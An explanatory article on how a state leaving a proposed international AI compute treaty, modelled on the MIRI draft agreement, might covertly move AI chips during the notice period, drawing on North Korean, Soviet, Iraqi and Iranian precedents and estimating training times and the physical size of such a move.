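# Covert relocation of AI chips by a state withdrawing from an international compute treaty

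## What an AI compute treaty would monitor, and what withdrawing from it means

An AI compute treaty is a proposed international agreement that would limit AI development by controlling the computer chips it depends on. Member states would report their chips, gather them in known buildings and let inspectors check how the chips are being used. No such treaty appears to exist, but researchers have drafted model texts, which need terms for withdrawal. Arms control treaties usually let a member withdraw after giving notice, and the member stays bound until the notice period ends. A government leaving a compute treaty on these terms would remain under inspection for some months after announcing its withdrawal, and it could use that time to move chips out of the inspectors' sight.

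### Why treaties would control chips

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of calculations on a body of data, spread across thousands of processors that work together for weeks or months. The result also depends on code and data, but anyone can copy those in moments, and no inspector can count the copies. Processors are easier to monitor because they are physical objects that have serial numbers, draw power and have to be transported.

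An *AI chip* is a processor specialised for training or running large AI models; the usual example is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that limits on training are practical to verify because these chips are expensive and specialised, and because frontier development takes thousands of them. It puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, 10,000 chips cost around $310 million, excluding buildings and electricity. The supply of chips also depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, as MIRI's *Summary* of the same proposal points out.

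The supply of AI chips is less concentrated than it was. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen model on in-house chips, and DeepSeek reportedly uses chips from Huawei, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). A treaty therefore has to count different kinds of chips on one scale. The *H100-equivalent* measures each chip's computing capacity relative to one H100. A chip with half the capacity of an H100 counts as 0.5, so 32 of them make 16 H100-equivalents.

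The size of a training run is the total number of *FLOP* it takes. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI believes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its model agreement, the *MIRI draft*, in November 2025 and has revised it since.

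The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is a trillion trillion operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have broken the ban. The drafters set the limit this low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. The draft therefore also restricts some research on algorithms and on more efficient chips.

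The draft ties its duties to hardware because inspectors cannot measure a FLOP total from outside a building. A *covered chip cluster* is a set of AI chips large enough to fall under the treaty, which in the MIRI draft means more than 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI compares that to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. States must bring their covered clusters into *declared facilities*, sites that they have reported to the treaty's inspectorate and opened to its monitoring. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, so that they can tell whether the chips are running existing models, which the draft allows, or training new ones. If they cannot verify what the chips in a facility are doing, the facility must shut down. Inspectors also oversee the transfer, decommissioning and destruction of chips, so a chip counts as missing if none of these explains its absence.

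Two institutions run the system. The *technical body* (in the draft, the Coalition Technical Body) tracks chips, monitors their use and updates technical definitions. The *Executive Council*, whose first members are the United States and China, sits above it and decides by unanimous consensus. Its powers include approving *challenge inspections*, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site. If the United States or China were the state withdrawing, it would have a say over inspections of its own territory unless the full text takes away its vote.

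Scher and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own plan. Because it leaves the chips in working order, a state that decided to break the rules might build a dangerous model quickly. The time from that decision to the completed violation is the state's *breakout time*. If the treaty instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips in order to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty would be enough. Keeping the chips also creates the danger that a state will covertly relocate them.

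### Lighter designs

Some plans would track only newly made chips, on the reasoning that new production will soon dwarf the existing stock. Scher and colleagues reject this because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. Under such a plan, a withdrawing state could move its older chips without creating any discrepancy in the monitoring records.

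MIRI's suggested path towards the full agreement also includes much weaker arrangements. In an early stage, the United States and China would track hardware domestically. Later, they would periodically tell each other about the capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems, and give advance notice of major training runs. If a government moved chips under such an arrangement, its last disclosure might become out of date, but no inspector would have a count to compare with it. An agreement only to warn the other side when something goes wrong would be weaker still. It would not cover chips, so a state could move all the chips out of its data centres without violating it.

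Relocation is a distinct offence, then, only where a treaty puts chips in custody.

### What counts as covert relocation

The *notice period* runs from a state's announcement of withdrawal to the day its treaty obligations end. In the MIRI draft it lasts 12 months. During that time, the technical body and the Executive Council may take steps to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate.

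*Covert relocation* means moving chips out of monitored custody without the notice and approval that the treaty requires. An approved transfer between declared facilities does not count. Moving chips after the withdrawal notice period ends breaks no obligation, because the treaty no longer binds the state. A withdrawing state can therefore commit this violation only during the notice period, so inspectors must prove when the chips left as well as that they are gone.

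Three other acts resemble covert relocation but call for different evidence. The first is an open refusal to let inspectors in. Everyone learns of the refusal at once, and the argument turns immediately to how the other members will respond. A refusal may also hide relocation, since inspectors locked out of a building cannot tell whether the chips are still inside.

A government may also leave the chips where they are and use them for a forbidden training run. Only checks on what the chips are computing would reveal this breach, because hardware counts, door seals and loading-bay cameras would show nothing wrong.

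Alternatively, the chips may never have been counted, because the state hid them before the treaty began. They would not appear in the treaty's records, so finding them would depend on intelligence agencies, supply-chain records and informants. Anews reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled. A treaty signed in such conditions would probably start with some chips already unaccounted for. That would complicate any later accusation, because a cluster discovered during the notice period might have been moved from a declared facility the month before or been in the same place for years.

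### Why a departing state might move its chips, and why it might not

Several provisions of the MIRI draft explain why a state that plans to withdraw might prefer to move its chips. It could instead expel the inspectors and start training with the chips where they are, with power, cooling and cabling already connected.

The exit clause gives a withdrawing state the clearest reason to hide its chips. If the other members may remove the state's capacity during the notice period, it stands to lose any chips in a declared facility, whether inspectors take them away or disable them on the spot. Under the article on disputes, the Executive Council may also respond to a confirmed violation by requiring a state to give up AI hardware. Once other methods have failed, the draft acknowledges a right to carry out narrow, targeted cyber and military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence,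 and every potential attacker knows where a declared facility is.

A government might also want a reserve of chips without a definite plan to use it. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A leader who assumes this may see a hidden stock as insurance. A state can also withdraw partly to bargain for better terms, and it would still want a reserve in case the talks fail.

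This suggests that a tough exit clause encourages the behaviour it is meant to prevent, although this is an inference from the structure of the draft and has never been tested under a treaty of this kind. If a state were sure it could leave with all its chips on the final day, it would gain little from secretly moving some of them in the third month, except protection from attack. But if it expects to lose them, it has a reason to move them before the final day.

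However, the state cannot train AI models with chips sitting in a warehouse. It needs a second site with a large power supply, cooling and fast connections between the machines, preferably built before the chips arrive. Scher and colleagues list power consumption, supply-chain records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections among the means of finding undeclared clusters, and any of these could expose a working cluster. Idle chips are easier to hide, and they would keep their value better than idle chips do today because the draft treaty also restricts research into more powerful chips.

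Discovery would also hurt the withdrawing state. Giving notice of withdrawal is a right, so other states cannot call it unlawful. But a state caught moving chips is violating a treaty that still binds it. Under the MIRI draft, it would have five days to answer an inquiry and could then face sanctions or a demand for its remaining hardware. The draft allows protective action when there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Anyone claiming to have such evidence would point to the missing chips, so scattering them to escape an attack might provoke one.

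On balance, covert relocation makes sense mainly for a government that expects its chips to be taken or destroyed before it is free to leave the treaty, has somewhere ready to put them, and thinks the other members will be slow to react. A state could move only a fraction of its chips and leave the rest running, which lowers the chance of detection and limits what it loses if the other members find out. Whether that fraction would be worth moving depends on how long those chips would take to train a dangerous model.

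### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The results of US-China talks on AI announced so far belong with the lightest designs. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within the latest round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also said that it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

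It is unclear whether that next round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the date as the 27th, evidently of November. A caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article of 24 November, still described the session as scheduled for that month. No report of the meeting had been found by 4 December, though the delegations may have met.

Its agenda, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it beforehand, was for the two sides to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The second step of MIRI's staged path includes secure channels between officials, disclosure of hardware and advance notice of training runs. The reported terms don't include hardware disclosure or notice of training runs.

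Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. On 20 November Trump announced that the two countries would draw up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. As reported, none of these announcements includes a binding limit on training compute or a duty to declare chips. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has called for a binding halt, urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

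A MIRI-style inspectorate would need Washington and Beijing to show each other their chip stocks, but current US policy is to limit the chips China can acquire. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's foreign ministry responded on 4 December by warning against a "technological iron curtain". Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

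## What states have done with controlled items when leaving or resisting arms treaties

No government has yet had to decide what to do with its AI chips while leaving a treaty, but several have faced a similar decision about plutonium, tanks or uranium-enrichment machines. North Korea is the closest precedent because it is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. The Soviet Union moved its tanks before a treaty limited them. Iraq hid equipment from inspectors the UN Security Council imposed on it after the Gulf War. Iran has shut inspectors out of its most important nuclear sites and threatened to leave the NPT, but it had not given notice of withdrawal by late November 2026.

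None of these governments secretly moved monitored items during a running notice period, so each case bears on only part of the problem.

### North Korea, 2002–2003

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that NPT members are not diverting material to weapons. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze a small reactor, a fuel factory and a plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel (a reprocessing plant) at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. The IAEA kept inspectors there permanently from 1994. Seals and cameras covered the frozen buildings and a cooling pond that held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, whose plutonium could be used in bombs.

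In October 2002 the US government said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records what followed almost day by day. On 12 December North Korea wrote that it would restart its facilities. It asked the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras and warned that it would otherwise act alone. The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked for a meeting of experts and for time to work out which equipment had to stay.

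On 21 December North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day they cut every seal at the fuel pond and disabled its cameras, and by the 24th they had done the same at the reprocessing plant. On the 27th the government told the inspectors to leave. The last two were due to leave on 31 December, ten days after the first seals were cut.

North Korea had announced its plans and inspectors were on the site, so the IAEA had no difficulty detecting what North Korea did. But the agency lost *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or altered the counted items since the last count. By 30 December it could no longer verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material. To rebuild the record, inspectors would have had to put back the seals and cameras and measure the material again. Instead, they took the cut metal seals home, as the IAEA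 reported just before its Board of Governors met on 6 January.

North Korea announced in 2003 that it had reprocessed the rods. In January 2004 its officials showed the pond to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The pond was empty, which confirmed that the rods were gone, but Hecker could not tell how much plutonium they had yielded. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

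The legal dispute is over North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. On 10 January 2003, North Korea declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Article X of the treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that have put the departing state's supreme interests at risk. North Korea claimed to have served nearly all of that notice ten years earlier. It had announced its withdrawal on 12 March 1993 and then, in June, "suspended the effectuation" of it, according to the IAEA fact sheet in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. The suspension came one day before the three months ended. In North Korea's view, it had only that one day left to serve when it lifted the suspension in 2003.

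Article X does not mention suspending a notice, which leaves some room for this reading, but the purpose of the notice period counts against it. The three months give other members time to negotiate and to take the matter to the Security Council, and they lose that time if a government can pause its notice on the last day and revive it a decade later. The extraordinary events North Korea cited in 1993 could also hardly explain a decision made in 2003. If the suspension cancelled the old notice, the January 2003 declaration was at best a new notice, and North Korea remained bound until April. NPT members have never formally settled the question, though several governments later proposed holding a departing state responsible for violations it committed while still a member.

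Under any of these readings, North Korea was still bound when it cut the seals in December. It argued at the time that the freeze came from its deal with Washington and was not the IAEA's business. The IAEA replied that the safeguards agreement, a separate contract that gives its inspectors their rights under the NPT, applied whatever happened to the freeze. If a compute treaty left the custody of chips to a side agreement between two governments, a state could make the same argument.

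The inspectorate and its board reacted quickly. On 6 January the Board deplored North Korea's actions "in the strongest terms" and demanded that inspectors return, while ElBaradei warned of a report to the Security Council (PBS, 2003). On 12 February the Board adopted another resolution, noting that North Korea had rejected the earlier ones (IAEA, 2003), and sent the case to the Council, which imposed no sanctions that year.

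### The Soviet Union, 1989–1991

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, capped the number of tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. A state with more than its share had to destroy or convert the surplus. The caps did not cover equipment east of the Urals.

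While diplomats were still negotiating, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals. This broke no treaty obligation, because none yet existed. But Moscow would not have to destroy the tanks it moved before signature, and it could bring them back by rail. Western governments knew of the transfers and objected that they undermined the bargain. A second dispute arose when Moscow claimed that equipment assigned to naval infantry and coastal defence units did not count towards the caps.

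The United States and its allies held back ratification until the Soviet government addressed both complaints. In a statement of 14 June 1991, the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals by the end of 1995. The pledge covered only part of the equipment that had been moved, but it was enough for ratification to proceed, and the treaty entered into force in 1992.

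A government that expects a compute treaty could likewise move its chips before the first count. The Soviet transfers became a bargaining issue because Western states could compare the official figures with their own estimates of Soviet holdings. For chips, the equivalent would be an estimate built from sales and production records before the treaty took effect.

### Iraq, 1991

Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to declare everything it had that could be used to make nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect, remove or destroy it. Iraq, which was not leaving a treaty, denied in its first declaration that it had any weapons-usable material.

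Thorne (1992), who led one of the inspection teams, describes the search in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. The first team arrived in mid-May and found the suspect buildings bombed and stripped of equipment. At Tuwaitha, the main nuclear centre, someone had scattered debris from elsewhere to cover traces of earlier work, and there were signs of burned records. The most useful clue came from Tarmiya, a site that Iraq said made transformers. Its enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets did not fit that explanation.

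Immediately after this team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away. The discs were magnets from calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by separating its isotopes in a magnetic field. A second team followed the equipment to the Abu Ghraib army barracks. According to the United Nations' *Field Coverage*, guards refused the team entry on 23 and 25 June and admitted it on 26 June, after the equipment had gone.

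On 28 June the inspectors went to another military camp, at Falluja, without telling the Iraqis where they were going. Guards again refused to let them in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it, caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads only partly covered, and photographed them in detail. Iraqi troops fired warning shots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraqis Fire Shots to Bar U.N. Look at Suspect Site* (1991). President George H. W. Bush did not rule out military action.

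The Security Council decided the same day to send a special mission to Baghdad (*United Nations Report, Friday, June 28*, 1991). The mission obtained no immediate concession, but on 7 July, nine days after the chase and facing a Security Council deadline, Iraq handed over a list of equipment and its locations. Thorne writes that most of it was buried at sites across the desert. The Iraqis had tried to blow some of it up, but the magnets were too thick. The declaration also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported. Inspectors began destroying the enrichment equipment in October.

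The inspectors succeeded because intelligence agencies told them where to look and because they arrived at Falluja without warning. At Abu Ghraib, Iraq had refused them access for three days, which gave it enough time to empty the camp. The MIRI draft gives a state five days to answer an inquiry. Disconnecting thousands of chips takes longer than driving away loaded trucks, but a state could remove chips already moved from a data centre to a warehouse within that time. It therefore matters whether inspectors can watch the exits while the government prepares its reply.

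Iraq had also moved highly enriched reactor fuel out of Tuwaitha at the height of the wartime bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. In this case, Iraqi officials readily showed inspectors the pits and helped them check the fuel. An emergency move need not cause a permanent loss if the government reports it and lets inspectors measure what it moved.

### Iran, from June 2025

Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium during a war, so it is hard to tell whether it was hidden, moved for protection, or damaged. The first sign of movement is a satellite image taken on 9 June 2025. *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025* (Balluffier, 2026) reports that it shows a truck carrying 18 large sealed barrels at the entrance to a tunnel complex near Isfahan. Some analysts thought the barrels might contain highly enriched uranium, while others suggested that Iran had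 staged the delivery as a signal or a deception. Experts cited by Ynet thought Iran was probably moving much of its stock underground, but nobody could confirm what the barrels held. *Le Monde* published the image only in March 2026.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit, but Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June and the IAEA cancelled the trip. A year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

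In a letter dated 13 June, Iran did announce "special measures to protect nuclear equipment and materials", in a translation from Dawn, but it did not explain what they were. The IAEA's current Director General, Rafael Grossi, took the letter to imply that Iran had protected its uranium, but said that inspectors had to return to confirm this, according to Global Issues' *Iran* (2025). Satellite images from the days before the American strikes of 22 June showed trucks that appeared to be sealing tunnel entrances at Isfahan and at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, according to OPB's *Satellites show damage to Iran's nuclear program* (2025). The images are consistent both with Iran protecting uranium already at the sites and with it hiding uranium that had just arrived.

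The IAEA said on 24 June that inspectors had last verified Iran's highly enriched uranium a few days before the war. It later estimated that on 13 June Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent uranium-235. Weapons typically use about 90 per cent. The IAEA had physically verified all but 8 kg of the 60 per cent material. Iran's stockpile was therefore unusually well measured when the war began, but within days inspectors could not say where it was.

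The IAEA withdrew its staff by the end of June for safety reasons. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Parliament had passed it with 221 of the 223 members present in favour, according to the Iranian news service Mehr. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, so the check was overdue by the end of July, as the agency told Iran at the time. An agreement signed in Cairo in September set out steps for resuming inspections, but Iran declared it terminated on 20 November.

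Iran gave inspectors partial access. By late February 2026 they had made at least one visit to every undamaged site that held nuclear material, but none to the sites that Israel and the United States had hit, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). On 6 February the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the Isfahan tunnels, and asked to check the uranium there. Iran refused, so the agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped until a visit to the Bushehr power station in June.

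Iran told the IAEA in February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA holds that Iran may not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran's security concern deserves some weight, because an attacker could use a report of the uranium's location to choose targets. Military action has twice followed IAEA findings, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* points out. But a state could make the same argument to hide a diversion, and inspectors cannot tell from outside which motive it has.

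The IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. On 13 November Grossi reported that the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. It had not verified the location of the 440.9 kg or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. This does not prove that Iran diverted any of it to weapons, as the Iranian news site Tabnak stressed when it published the text. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said that month that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

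Iran also began to talk more openly about leaving the NPT. In September lawmakers submitted an exit bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said on 1 November that Iran was still a member and upheld its commitments (Khatiri, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, 2026). Later that month Ebrahim Azizi, the head of parliament's national security committee, said parliament could pass an exit law very quickly once the leadership decided, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The latest available reports, from late November, mention no formal notice of withdrawal.

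If Iran gave notice now, its most sensitive material would already be unaccounted for when the three-month notice period began, and inspectors would have no recent count to check against. A state planning to leave a compute treaty could create the same situation by restricting access on grounds of safety or security before announcing its withdrawal.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Did the state leave? | Did others detect movement? | Did inspectors recover the items? | Did detection change the outcome? |
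|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2002–2003 | Yes, on a disputed legal basis | They saw the seals cut, but lost track of the fuel after expulsion | No | No |
| Soviet Union, 1989–1991 | No, the transfers came before signature | Yes | No, but Moscow promised to destroy or convert some equipment | Yes, it led to the 1991 pledge |
| Iraq, 1991 | No, it was resisting UN inspections | Yes, within days | Yes, most of the known enrichment equipment | Yes |
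| Iran, from June 2025 | Not by late November 2026 | They suspected it from satellite images but could not confirm it | No | Not so far |

Detection changed the outcome where other governments had leverage and were prepared to use it. NATO states could withhold ratification of a treaty that Moscow wanted. Iraq had just lost a war, was under sanctions and faced a credible threat of more bombing. North Korea's opponents had no comparable leverage, and an attack risked a war on the peninsula. In Iran, force did not substitute for access by inspectors. US and Israeli attacks damaged its enrichment plants, but neither round revealed where the uranium was, and the first ended near-daily inspections of a stock that inspectors had just verified.

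Four cases are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a random sample, because a relocation that nobody noticed would not be among them. Baker's wider review, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), has the same problem. He found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems, but these had faced few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker systems that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, as happened in Iraq before 1991. Iran does not contradict his finding about the strongest systems, because it stopped applying the stronger inspection rules, known as the Additional Protocol, in February 2021. The review mostly covers whether inspectors catch cheating while they still have access, so it is less informative about a government that sends them away.

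### Where chips differ from uranium, tanks and enrichment machines

Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, so inspectors can measure a sealed container without relying on its label, and swabs from a building may reveal material that left years ago. A chip emits nothing comparable when switched off, and processors leave no residue in an empty server room that would identify them. For chips, inspectors must therefore rely on serial numbers, seals, cameras and electronic checks, or watch what leaves the gate, as American and Soviet inspectors once did at missile factories. This difference matters less at a distance. Radiation did not help anyone find Iran's uranium from orbit, because the signal is too weak to detect through a mountain.

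The need for power and cooling helps inspectors. Uranium remains fully usable in a bomb programme while sealed in a tunnel, but relocated chips need a powered and cooled site before they can train anything. An unusually large electricity supply could expose that site, as it drew attention to Tarmiya. But chips in storage would be as hard to detect as stored uranium, so a state could wait until the notice period ended before switching them on.

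How long the state could wait depends on how quickly its chips become obsolete. Enriched uranium stays just as useful for a human lifetime, and armies keep tanks for decades. But a chip that is among the best today may be a poor choice within a few years, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A long-term hidden reserve of chips is therefore less attractive than a stock of uranium, though obsolescence does little to discourage a state that needs to hide its chips for only 12 months.

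Ownership may be the difference with the least predictable effects. The items in the four cases belonged to governments or armies, but private companies own many AI chips and rent them to customers. A government that wanted to remove the chips would have to get the owners' cooperation or seize them. Either way, invoices, insurance policies and customer complaints could leave traces, and more employees would know. But companies routinely replace, repair and resell hardware, so a suspicious shipment of chips may have an ordinary explanation, whereas there was no innocent reason to drive calutron magnets out of the back of an army camp.

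Engineers can also build verification features into chips, an option that none of the earlier items offered inspectors. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, such features could reduce the foreseeable problems of checking an AI treaty to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is more guarded, saying that the available methods vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

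## How many missing chips would matter, and how soon

Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, so they know how large a loss they must be able to detect. Chips have no equivalent threshold, because a few chips can do the same training as many if they run for longer. The size of a dangerous loss therefore depends on what a state wants to train and how soon other governments would stop it.

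### Training time

A simple formula gives the length of a training run:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so their useful speed is below their maximum. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 working in 8-bit arithmetic, with a maximum of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, does useful work half the time. That gives about 10^15 useful FLOP per second, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic. On 1,000 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP then takes 10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15), or a million seconds, which is 11.6 days. Scher and colleagues get 11.7 days because they use a slightly lower speed. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent useful time, every run would take about two and a half times as long.

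Training the largest models takes far more than 10^24 FLOP. In September 2026, the non-profit research institute Epoch AI still listed xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites newer numbers from the New York Times that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP, about twice as much.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP (the draft's ban) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 10^27 FLOP (about GPT-6 Astra) |
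|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 58 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 19 months | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 16 years | 32 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 160 years | 320 years |

A state with 1,000 hidden chips could break the treaty's main limit in under two weeks, but it could not repeat Grok 4's training run soon enough to matter.

The formula covers only the final training run. Developers also use chips for experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A state that had to discover its own methods would need much more chip time than the table shows, though copying a known method would reduce the time needed for experiments.

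### Why the number of chips is not enough

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a state needs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* assumes a threefold gain each year and suggests that recent progress has been much faster. Even at the threefold rate, 10,000 chips that need 19 months to match Grok 4 would need about six months with methods one year newer, and two months with methods two years newer. A withdrawing state could resume the restricted research as well as the training.

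A state could also start from an existing model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model or train it further. A thousand chips would reach the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training in 28 hours, and 16 unmonitored H100s would take 73 days.

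It is hard to predict how much capability further training would add, but GPT-5 suggests that it can add a lot. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could, and the result was the best model available at its release in August 2025. But a hidden project might lack the experienced staff and training data that OpenAI had.

Hidden chips could also run many copies of an existing model, for example to write software or help with AI research. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the model, and 1,000 could hold about 75 copies, each handling many tasks at once. The chips would be useful from the first day because the model is already trained. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were clearly capable enough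 for this to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. More recent models are stronger, but when Epoch AI tested six of them on its own work in November 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Publications* page.

The H100-equivalent is also an imperfect measure of the capacity to run models, because it counts only arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and communication between chips. Epoch, which included both, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A thousand H100-equivalents of newer hardware may therefore run more copies of a model than 1,000 actual H100s.

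*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the missing chips across the whole country.

### The physical size of a move

The table gives rough estimates based on Nvidia's specifications for the DGX H100, a server that holds eight H100 chips. Each server weighs about 130 kg, takes up 0.15 cubic metres and draws up to 10.2 kW. The table uses an assumed load of 50 packed servers per lorry and excludes network switches, storage and cables.

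| | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 125 | 1,250 |
| Weight, unpacked | 16 tonnes | 163 tonnes |
| Volume, unpacked | 19 m³ | 192 m³ |
| Lorries | 3 | 25 |
| Maximum server load | 1.3 MW | 13 MW |

Epoch AI's figures for whole fleets support the power estimate. OpenAI reported using about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts to 103,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Each H100-equivalent therefore used about 1.9 kW in 2023 and 1.1 kW in 2025, so 10,000 of them would need 11 to 19 MW.

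Newer machines are easier to move. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system provides about 180 H100-equivalents, weighs around 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kW. Fifty-six racks would provide 10,000 H100-equivalents, weigh less than half as much as the equivalent older servers and draw about half the power. But these racks need liquid cooling, which an ordinary warehouse does not have.

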